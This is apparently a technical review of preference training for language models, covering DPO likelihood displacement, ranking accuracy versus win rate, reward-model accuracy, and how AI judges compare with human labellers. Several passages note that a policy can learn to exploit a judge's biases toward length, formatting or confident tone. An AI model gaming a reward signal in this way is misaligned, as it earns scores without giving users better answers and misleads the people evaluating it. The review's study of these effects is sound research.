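Suppose each token had only two weights, one for agreement and one for brevity: (1, 1) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−2, 0) for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its representation in the direction of the difference between their weights, (1, 1). The score of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" stays the same, and that of "Yes" rises by 2. "No" now scores higher than "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most. Both tokens in the pair have negative agreement weights, so the subtraction cancels most of the disagreement and leaves a direction towards agreement.

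For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

H_w is the sum of the model's internal representations over the positions in the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is zero if the two sums are identical and strongly negative if they have nothing in common. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm.

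Training Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the preferred responses were refusals. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

The implicit reward of a response can fall during training and still be positive, which means that the response is more probable than under the reference model. *ACPO* (2026) describes likelihood displacement of this kind in models that process both images and text. With DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to about −25. The chosen responses had therefore lost only part of an earlier gain, which is a milder problem than the one in the single-token tests.

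### Why some decline is expected

In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that the preferred responses should lose probability under the usual recipe. Their argument rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]$$

The left side is the average change in log-probability over the reference model's own responses. The right side is zero before training and negative once the policy differs from the reference model. If a model splits its probability evenly between two responses and then shifts to 90% and 10%, one log-probability rises by 0.59 and the other falls by 1.61, so the average change is −0.51.

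If developers fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses, those responses resemble samples from it, so on average they have to become less probable as the policy changes. An experiment with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries was consistent with this. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward for chosen responses stayed above zero.

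Rafailov and colleagues later tested whether the decline lowers response quality. As the preferred responses became less likely, win rate first rose and then fell, much as it did when KL divergence grew. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even needed for improvement.

This is a good reason not to treat every decline as a failure, but it doesn't explain where the probability goes. In the four-response example, the policy that wins 67% of comparisons and the policy that wins 18% both satisfy the identity. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses can't be the whole cause either, because Razin and colleagues saw similar drops in models that had skipped it. *From r to Q* acknowledges that the usual recipe lowers the likelihood of all the data "in favor of extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting. Finding out whether those responses are good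 requires sampling from the model.

### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath, who also co-wrote the original ranking accuracy study, turn this point into a theorem. They ask which ways of scoring a model depend only on the prompts, pairs of responses and raters' choices in preference data. They set two conditions.

The first requirement, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, where there is one prompt, the model always gives the same response, and the opponent always gives a different one. The score must then be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that raters prefer the model's response to the opponent's.

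Under the second condition, prevalence-consistency, a model that behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B 70% of the time must have a score equal to 0.3 times A's score plus 0.7 times B's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

Only one family of scores meets both conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{opponent}}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

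The proof starts from the fact that any model is a mixture of models that each give a single response. The second condition then makes the overall score a weighted average over combinations of prompt, response and opposing response, and the first condition gives the value of each combination. When h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

Ranking accuracy violates both conditions, as the four-response example shows. A model that picks at random between the reference model and the trained policy for each answer gives the chosen response a probability of 0.125 and the rejected one 0.155, so its ranking accuracy is 0%. The second condition requires 50%, because the two original models score 0% and 100%. The win rate meets this condition, at 34%, halfway between the original models' 50% and 18%. Ranking accuracy violates the first condition when a model always writes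 the bad response. Such a model gives both the chosen and the rejected response zero probability, and the definition counts a tie as correct, so its ranking accuracy is 100%.

A lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate either, even when the responses are freshly sampled from the current policy. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three responses in which the policy with the lower loss also has the lower win rate. They report win rates of 54% for that policy and 67% for the other. Recalculating from the probabilities they state gives about 51% and 78%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

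A critic can reject the averaging condition because an average does not measure the worst case. The developer of a medical assistant, for example, may care most about the worst answer in a thousand. A critic can also reject the restriction to preference data, since raters' choices may not reveal whether an answer is true or how much harm a bad one would do. Zhang and Ranganath accept that other measures can be justified, but only with assumptions from outside the data.

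The theorem also does not specify h or the opponent, and these choices can affect which model scores higher. Suppose every response from model A has a 60% chance of beating the opponent, while half of model B's responses have a 99% chance and the other half 15%. By ordinary win rate, A leads by 60% to 57%. If h is the log of the odds, B leads by 1.43 to 0.41. When Bradley-Terry holds, the best possible policy is the same for all versions of win rate, but the ranking of two imperfect policies can still depend on the version used.

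### Judging without being able to write

Perhaps the clearest evidence that ranking ability and response quality can diverge comes from an experiment in the 2025 study of implicit rewards by Razin and colleagues. The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is much easier than finding one. Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle, and both responses listed the network's points in some order. Only the preferred response's order formed a Hamiltonian cycle.

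After training on these pairs, Pythia 1B's implicit reward was higher for the right response in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But when asked to produce a cycle, Pythia 1B never generated a correct one, even for the networks it had trained on.

There is also a general proof that ranking ability and response quality can diverge. An implicit reward can place every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ and β both at 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the policy could rank perfectly and still succeed fewer than three times in a billion.

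That proof concerns implicit rewards, but a similar argument applies to the policy's own probabilities. Ten points can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and each cycle corresponds to 20 of them because it can start at any point and run in either direction. A policy that made the correct cycle's 20 orders very slightly more probable than all the others would have a ranking accuracy of 100% but would write a correct cycle only about once in 181,000 attempts.

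Puzzles of this kind are an extreme case, since most chat prompts have many acceptable answers that a model can already write. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that ranking ability and response quality also diverged on ordinary preference data. They used the IPO loss to train offline and online versions of a model with 770 million parameters. The offline version learned from a fixed set of response pairs. The online version learned from pairs it had just generated, which were labelled by a separate preference model trained on the same fixed set. A larger model, with 11 billion parameters, was used in place of human raters to label the fixed set and judge the win rates.

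| | Offline training | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward accuracy on the fixed pairs | Rose to 60–70% | Stayed just below 50% |
| Win rate at the same KL divergence | Lower | Generally higher |
| Log-probability of the preferred responses | Fell most | Fell less |

The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though they ordered the fixed pairs no better than chance. Among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate had little correlation. Tang and colleagues measured accuracy on 256 pairs, so each figure has a sampling error of about six points, but the accuracy gap between online and offline policies is larger.

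They suggest that during online training, the policy never becomes a good classifier of any fixed set of pairs, because it starts producing different pairs as soon as it gets better at ordering the latest ones. Each update still directly affects the policy's output, since it moves probability between responses the policy is likely to write. Offline training, by contrast, can order pairs correctly by making the preferred responses unlikely and the rejected ones even less likely.

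Tang and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the gap between online and offline training. They trained an offline policy on all the pairs from an online run, shuffled. This closed little of the gap on most of the datasets, so the variety of the data wasn't the main reason for it. Pairs written by the strongest online policy didn't help much either. Pairs were more useful when at least one response came from the SFT model, where training begins. Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

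The study used small models and cautions that stronger ones might behave differently. It also doesn't show that ranking ability is unimportant, because the online policies learned from separate preference models that ranked responses more accurately than the offline policies did. Those preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%.

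### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Accuracy matters more when the judge is a separate reward model used for best-of-N sampling. The policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one, so the reward model only has to rank. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 strongly predicted best-of-N performance. In RLHF, an important factor was whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

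How well ranking accuracy predicts response quality depends heavily on the test pairs. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers trained the same 8B model with GRPO against 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, an existing benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the quality of the resulting policies, while accuracy on the researchers' own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy on its pairs, which test whether a reward model can adapt to individual users, predicts policy quality better than accuracy on other benchmarks does. In both cases the researchers were testing their own benchmark, so independent replications would be valuable.

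Another possibility is that reward models often choose correctly for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a rationale with their verdict. Verdict accuracy alone was a weak predictor of policy quality after RLHF. A score based on both the verdict and the rationale correlated at 0.947 with policy quality on HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks tested.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a more basic explanation: ranking errors differ in how much they affect training. They analyse policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, where responses share no features, the score that determines a response's probability changes at the rate

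$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where r(y) is the reward and V is the policy's current average reward. An error on a response the policy almost never writes has little effect, because π_θ(y) is close to zero. An error on a response with below-average reward usually does little harm either, as long as the mistaken reward stays below average and the response isn't one of the best.

Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, and all the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the mediocre response's score initially grows at a rate of 0.102, about 12 times the best one's rate of 0.0084. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response 0, its score shrinks and only the best response's score grows. The policy would then improve faster,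 although the reward model would be less accurate because it no longer ranks the mediocre response above the bad ones.

The formula also shows why two equally accurate reward models can train a policy at very different speeds. Dividing every reward by 100 leaves the rankings unchanged but makes each update 100 times smaller. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work finding that both the accuracy of a reward model and the spread of its scores affect RLHF.

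Shang and colleagues then built versions of accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm. These usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The theory covers only a single prompt and a much simpler model than a neural network.

In some of their PPO runs, Zhang and Ranganath replaced the learned reward model with the judge they also used to measure win rates. The ranges below cover four strengths of the KL penalty.

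| Dataset | Accuracy of the learned reward model | Win rate with the learned reward model | Win rate with the judge itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 81% | 55–70% | 42–55% |
| OpenAssistant | 83% | 58–67% | 44–54% |

The judge was fully accurate by definition, yet the policies trained on its judgments were worse on both datasets. Zhang and Ranganath attribute such shortfalls to the difficulty of optimisation. Noise may have contributed, because the judge compared each new response with one randomly sampled response from the original model, while the learned reward model scored each response individually.

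## AI-labelled preferences and AI judges as ground truth

Ranking accuracy and win rate both depend on a judgment about which response is better, and in much of the research described so far a language model made that judgment. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, so ranking accuracy on that dataset measures agreement with GPT-4. GPT-4 models also judge the comparisons in AlpacaEval, the source of many of the win rates quoted above. Chen and colleagues, who also used a GPT-4 judge, regard human win rates as the gold standard, but add that these can depend on who the raters are.

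If the same family of models labels the preference data and judges the answers, ranking accuracy and win rate can rise together simply because training has moved the policy towards that family's preferences. The comparisons of training methods by Yuan, Deng and their colleagues have this weakness because they combine UltraFeedback labels with AlpacaEval 2 win rates. A policy that learned to favour long, heavily formatted answers could gain on both measures if GPT-4 rates such answers highly, whether or not people do.

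Experiments on HH-RLHF have a different problem, because people labelled the pairs and a language model judged the win rates. If the judge applies different standards from the crowdworkers, a policy can get better at predicting their choices while its win rate falls. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) compared the verdicts of 50 open-weight judges with human labels. On HH-RLHF the two matched in 55% of pairs, or 58% after averaging over both orders of the responses. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may agree with crowdworkers more often than these models do. Still, some of the late divergence between accuracy and win rate may come from disagreement between the crowdworkers and the judge, rather than from a conflict between ranking and writing.

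### How much label noise can explain

Wrong labels lower the score of a good ranker, so one might suspect that ranking accuracy is low only because the labels are bad. A simple formula tests this. Let A be the share of pairs the model truly ranks as people would, and let ρ be the probability that a label matches human judgment. The model's ranking agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

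$$M = \rho A + (1-\rho)(1-A)$$

With ρ = 0.8, a perfect ranker scores 80%. Solving for A gives the true accuracy behind a measured score:

$$A = \frac{M - (1-\rho)}{2\rho - 1}$$

| Share of labels that match human judgment (ρ) | Score of a perfect ranker | True accuracy behind a measured 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 56.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 58.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 75.0% |

A plausible level of label noise changes the estimate by only a few points. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 55% only if the labels matched human judgment just 56% of the time. Noise of this kind also moves scores towards 50% but never past it, so it can't produce the raw scores of 23% to 24% on SHP.

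Label noise multiplies the differences between models' scores by 2ρ − 1. At ρ = 0.8, a real gain of five points appears as three, and a sampling error of three points in the score becomes an error of five points in the estimate of A. Noisy labels therefore make small improvements from preference training easier to miss. However, the average measured change of 0.2 points between the SFT and DPO versions of Zephyr and Tulu 2 would still correspond to a real change of only about 0.3 points at this ρ.

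The low scores also occur on datasets labelled by people, where mistakes by an AI labeller can't be the cause, but human labels are noisy too. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *TaP* that earlier studies commonly report 60% to 75% agreement between annotators. If two raters each match the consensus with probability ρ and err independently, they agree with probability ρ² + (1 − ρ)², so 60% agreement implies a ρ of about 0.72. With labels that noisy, the best normalized score of any preference-tuned model on the HH-RLHF test split, 52.5%, would correspond to a true accuracy of about 56%.

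### When the model and the labels share mistakes

The formula fails if the model tends to err on the same pairs as the labels. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are mislabelled and a model ranks 70 correctly. If its errors are independent of the label errors, it would score 62%. If its 30 mistakes include all 20 mislabelled pairs, it agrees with the labels on those 20 and on the 70 it ranks correctly, so it scores 90%. If its mistakes include none of the mislabelled pairs, it scores 50%. The model's score can therefore fall anywhere from 50% to 90% depending on this overlap, and a larger sample doesn't remove the uncertainty.

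Length is an obvious source of such overlap. If a labeller gives long answers too much credit, some pairs will be mislabelled in favour of the longer response. Total probability favours short responses, so the model will often rank these pairs correctly but be marked wrong, which lowers its ranking accuracy. Average probability per token tends to favour longer responses, so the same bias may make the normalized ranking accuracy too high.

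Style and a shared model family can also make a policy agree with AI labels for reasons unrelated to quality. A policy fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers gives high probability to text that reads like GPT-4's. If GPT-4 also favours such text when it labels pairs, the policy will agree with its labels because of that shared style. The only direct way to measure this effect is to have people label the same pairs.

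### How often people and AI judges agree

Jin and colleagues drew 300 prompts, each with two responses from different models, from a Chinese preference dataset they had generated with language models. Three PhD students with research interests in computer science chose the better response or declared a tie. GPT-4 and five open models labelled the same pairs, with each pair presented in both orders.

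The students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of the pairs. A student and an AI annotator agreed on 74% to 90%, and two AI annotators agreed on just under 90% to 96%. Ties were apparently counted, since Jin and colleagues mention excluding only AI labels that gave no usable preference, at most seven, and the agreement rates among the students correspond to whole numbers out of 300.

Agreement between the students and the AI annotators varied more with the student than with the AI. Averaged over the six AI annotators, agreement was 78% for one student, 83% for another and 87% for the third. Averaged over the students, it was between 79% and 84% for every AI annotator. The AI annotators seem to be better stand-ins for people than other people are, but three raters with similar training are weak evidence for a claim about human preferences, particularly in a dataset meant to cover over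 700 university subjects.

The pairs may also have been easy to rank. The responses came from 65 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues kept five responses per prompt and always included GPT-4's, so many pairs probably contained a strong answer and a weak one.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much lower agreement on a broader collection of 50,013 response pairs from 17 public datasets, including HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback. On average, any two of the 21 AI judges agreed on 74.0% of pairs. On held-out pairs, the judges matched the reference labels 66.5% of the time. Those labels came from people, AI models or benchmark designers.

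At the other extreme, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked an AI model to mark answers to mathematics, reading and multiple-choice questions as correct or incorrect, and gave it the reference answer to each question. Eleven people checked a sample of these labels.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human, Jin and colleagues | 77–80% | 300 Chinese prompts, three students |
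| Human with AI, Jin and colleagues | 74–90% | The same pairs, six AI annotators |
| AI with AI, Jin and colleagues | 90–96% | The same pairs |
| AI with AI, Cao and colleagues | 74.0% | 50,013 pairs, 21 judges |
| AI with reference labels, Cao and colleagues | 66.5% | Held-out pairs from 17 datasets |
| Human with AI, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | 97.5% | 3,212 human annotations, reference answer supplied |

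How well AI judges match people depends on the task, so no single number describes it. The match is nearly perfect when judges compare an answer with a known solution, but when they choose between two acceptable replies, it varies with the pairs and the people.

### Why agreement among judges doesn't prove them right

Agreement among judges shows that they apply the same standard, but that standard could be a bad one. Judges that always picked the longer response, for example, would agree 100% of the time.

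The figures from Cao and colleagues suggest that AI judges have much in common beyond what the labels capture. If each judge matched the reference label 66.5% of the time and their errors were independent, two judges would agree on about 55% of pairs, but they actually agree on 74%. The judges may be making the same mistakes or correctly rejecting the same bad labels, and agreement rates alone can't show which.

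Mukherjee and Sitaram found a case where the shared standard is clearly wrong. In the difficult pairs of the LLMBar benchmark, one response is correct but plain, and the other looks better but is worse. Averaged over both orders of the responses, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human label in only 45.6% of these pairs, and 72% of the judges did worse than chance. Always picking the shorter response matched the label in 79.9%. The same judges reached a median of 89% on the benchmark's easy pairs, so most of them could follow the task. A majority vote would do little to correct errors that so many judges share.

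### Pairs on which judges split

Cao and colleagues also examined disputed pairs, on which at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict chose the less popular response. There were 11,524 of them, or 23% of the collection, which came from public preference datasets. Two judges agreed on these pairs 49.8% of the time on average, a figure that follows from how the pairs were selected. When 21 judges split 14 to 7, two chosen at random agree 53% of the time, and when they split 11 to 10, two agree 48% of the time. The share of pairs that are disputed is therefore more informative than the agreement rate on them.

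Such pairs are hard for people too. Seven human raters judged 21 of the disputed cases and agreed with one another 57.6% of the time. The researchers picked these cases because AI judges disagreed on them, so the selection alone doesn't explain the low agreement among people. Still, 21 curated cases are too few for a precise estimate. The full human study added two easier cases, and most AI judges chose the same winner as most people in 13 of the 22 cases with a human majority.

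The judges disagreed mostly about which qualities mattered more. For each pair, they also said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or specificity. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of these comparisons, a figure that excludes two judges with severe position bias. In one SHP pair, a user asks which type of stand mixer to buy. All seven human raters found one reply more concise and the other more vivid and better at storytelling. Three preferred the first, three preferred the second and one abstained. The dataset still labels one reply as preferred, and a model that ranks the other higher counts as wrong.

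Judges agreed less about the responses' attributes when they chose different winners. In those cases, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time. Some of their disputes are therefore about facts, and in those disputes one side is mistaken.

A judge could report how divided people are likely to be instead of naming a winner. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to do this with the reward

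$$R = 1 - (p-y)^2$$

where p is the stated probability that raters prefer response B, and y is 1 if the sampled rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of raters prefer B, a judge that answers 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while one that always answers 1 earns 0.70. The honest probability earns the most, even though each training pair has only one vote. This matters for ranking accuracy because the highest accuracy the training objective allows depends on vote shares that most datasets don't record.

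With this method, a version of Gemma 2 9B agreed with human annotators on 73.2% of pairs in PandaLM, a separate test set, and did better than GPT-4. Most of the evidence is less direct, because Li and colleagues lacked enough human votes and had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate votes under a range of personas instead. The trained model therefore learned from simulated disagreement, which may differ from how people actually disagree.

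### Position, length and model family

Many AI judges favour the response in a particular position, either first or second. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the results. Across eight benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of the judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested from 57.7% to 62.5%. On the difficult LLMBar pairs, it lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because the position bias had partly hidden a bias towards length.

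Length bias is harder to remove, since a longer answer may really be better. Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval in 2024 to adjust for it. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two responses and the difficulty of the prompt, then set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate.

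In a simplified example, a model wins 60% of its comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41. If the regression attributes 0.30 of that to longer answers, 0.11 remains, and the length-controlled win rate is about 53%. The adjustment can change how two models compare. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, adding an SFT term to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate but left the raw win rate unchanged.

The correction adjusts only for length. If a judge favours bullet points or a confident tone too much, that bias remains, and a policy trained on the same judge's labels can learn to exploit it.

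In another experiment, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier to predict the human label from a judge's internal activations. On the difficult LLMBar pairs, it was right 84.6% of the time, far more often than the judges' own verdicts. When they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, such as formatting and position, its accuracy fell to 68.6%. The judges' networks therefore contained useful information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect, but a large part of the classifier's success came from surface cues.

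Researchers have also reported that judges favour their own output. TaP offers a rough check on whether this extends to a judge's model family, because GPT-4 labelled the training data and both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 graded the results. Jin and colleagues trained ten models with DPO, once on TaP and once on Huozi-RLHF, a Chinese dataset with human labels. The judges then graded the models' answers on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark.

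Both judges gave all ten models a higher overall score after training on TaP, but the average advantage was 0.49 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.32 with DeepSeek-V3. A preference by GPT-4o for its own model family would produce this pattern, though DeepSeek-V3's scores were also somewhat less spread out, which explains part of the gap. The datasets also differ in prompts and size, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4's labels were better than human ones.

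### Errors in UltraFeedback

Some of UltraFeedback's labels contradicted GPT-4's own written assessments. The dataset has scores for individual qualities, plus an overall score from 1 to 10 with a written critique. In 2023 the data-labelling company Argilla found responses with an overall score of 10 whose critiques were highly negative. In many cases the intended score was 1. The dataset's creators later corrected the problem, but older copies remained in use.

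In any version of the dataset that picks the preferred response by overall score, this error makes one of the worst responses the chosen one. A model that ranks well would be marked wrong on nearly every such pair. But Argilla found hundreds of cases among almost 64,000 prompts, far too few to explain why models misrank about 45% of the pairs.

Close calls are a larger concern. In preliminary tests, Jin and colleagues found that AI judges often gave similar responses identical scores when grading them separately, so they switched to direct comparisons. GPT-4 saw all four UltraFeedback responses together, which should help, but it still had to score them on a coarse scale. A small difference in score may be weak evidence of which response people would prefer. This fits the higher accuracies that Deng and colleagues obtained on pairs that were not close calls.

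### Votes from real users

Votes on public websites seem to offer an alternative to both hired raters and AI judges. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and sorted them into four levels, which reduces the effect of differences in popularity between questions.

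Four AI judges largely failed to recover this order. The average rank correlation between their judgments and the votes was −0.13 for ChatGPT, −0.08 for DeepSeek, about zero for Llama and 0.18 for Claude. A simple predictor based on text embeddings, which represent the text as a list of numbers, reached 0.21.

Zhang and colleagues link the gap to a preference for explicit reasoning. When asked to write answers for higher levels of engagement, language models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Votes on real answers were more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable wording, and had a weak negative association with explicit logic. The scores for these qualities also came from a language model, but they correlated closely with human scores on a sample of 100 questions.

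When 100 annotators compared ordinary AI answers with matched answers from the websites, they preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of 134 comparisons, so AI judges do not necessarily misunderstand what people want. The annotators also thought the website answer looked more human 93.3% of the time. People may upvote a joke or a moving story but still choose a thorough explanation when asked which answer they would endorse.

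Zhang and colleagues treat votes as a sign of engagement, not as a direct measure of preference. The same caution applies to SHP. Low ranking accuracy on SHP shows that a model's probabilities don't follow Reddit users' upvotes, but it is weaker evidence that the model can't recognise a helpful answer.

### Training on a weak model's labels

The main argument for AI labels is their low cost. The study by Cao and colleagues took 182.7 million model calls, a scale no human panel could match. An AI judge can also look at every pair twice and apply the same instructions throughout. But large commercial models can still be expensive, so Jin and colleagues used GPT-4 to label only the pairs whose prompts it had generated.

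Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, asked whether a very small model could label preference data. They trained models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of a dataset's original labels, then used them to label the remaining 70%. They trained a larger model on the new labels with DPO and, for comparison, trained the same kind of model on the original labels for the same 70%.

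Their method gives each pair a weight based on the small model's confidence:

$$w = 2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

Here s_w and s_l are the small model's scores for its preferred and rejected responses. A difference of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, while a difference of 0.1 gives 0.05, so pairs with similar scores barely affect training.

The next table shows the percentage of cases in which a reward model scored the trained model's response above an SFT model's. The middle column shows results for an earlier, unweighted method, in which the small model itself learns through DPO and labels pairs by its implicit reward. TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit summaries.

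| Larger model | Dataset | Original labels | Weak labels, earlier method | Weak labels with confidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | HH-RLHF | 56.9 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| OPT 13B | TL;DR | 57.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| OPT 13B | UltraFeedback | 61.3 | 63.4 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HH-RLHF | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | TL;DR | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | UltraFeedback | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.1 |

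With confidence weights, the weak labels beat the original labels in five of the six rows. Afzali and colleagues call the original labels "human" throughout, but GPT-4 produced the ones in UltraFeedback, so only the HH-RLHF and TL;DR rows compare a weak model's labels with human labels.

The benefit is plausibly real, because a model fitted to thousands of votes averages out the quirks of individual raters, and the weighting reduces the influence of pairs that nobody could judge with confidence. A single crowdworker's vote on such a pair may be worse than no label.

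The results are hard to take at face value. On HH-RLHF, the new method's small models matched the human label in about 63% to 64% of pairs, while the earlier method's matched it in only 52% to 53%, close to chance. Yet Qwen2.5 14B scored 81.4% when trained on the earlier method's labels, above the 78.8% it reached with the human labels. Random labels would give DPO no consistent direction, so the earlier method's labels must have contained some pattern, possibly length, that the evaluating reward model scores highly. That pattern had little to do with the choices of the people who labelled HH-RLHF.

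The evaluation has other weaknesses. The reward model for HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and the new method's labeller is itself a small reward model trained with the same kind of loss. The two could make the same errors, which human raters would notice. The opponent may also have differed between columns, because the researchers fine-tuned the larger model on whichever responses the labels marked as preferred. If poor labels weakened this SFT model, they also made the opponent easier to beat. Each result also comes from a single run.

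The scores show that a policy trained on weak labels can do about as well on a reward model as one trained on the original labels. They don't measure whether people would prefer that policy's answers, but a blind comparison by human raters could settle this. Chen and colleagues warn that when language models with poor ranking ability judge other models or help to improve themselves, their errors can feed back into training.

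### Combining human and AI labels

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on preference pairs labelled by both people and language models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and used human annotators where they expected the most benefit. The annotators first verified a small set of pairs. The team then trained a reward model, found the verified pairs it got wrong, and searched the larger pool for similar ones. Several language models labelled these new pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. The team repeated this cycle eight times.

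A second stage needed no further human work. A pair could keep its original label if that label matched the current reward model's ranking, and language models re-examined the rest. A separate reward model, trained only on the human-verified data, provided another check.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of this process in a single cycle and measured the resulting reward model's average score across several benchmarks. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which they say may be random variation. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Adding human-labelled examples to the prompt improved the language models' labels, and the resulting reward model scored 0.9 points higher than with plain AI labelling.

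How much human annotators contributed depended heavily on their working conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, as in most preference datasets, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. It reached 72.1 when they also had notes, drafted by a language model, on the type of task and what a good answer should contain. It reached 74.2 under the full protocol, which required them to check facts with a search engine and to have code run. They could also consult language models, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

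The gain of 0.4 points from plain human labels falls within the differences of up to 0.6 points that Liu and colleagues found between comparable subsets of the data. Quick human judgments may therefore be hardly more useful than quick AI ones. People added most when they had the time and tools to check their answers, but AI also helped produce those labels.

The project also found evidence that public preference datasets contain many wrong labels. In an early version of the data, training on another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting reward model, whereas curated pairs kept raising the score. The team then took pairs that the curation had rejected, swapped the preferred and dispreferred responses, and added them back. In the final version, this raised the 8B model's average score across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. So large a gain would be unlikely unless a large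 share of the original labels were backwards, at least by the standards of those benchmarks.
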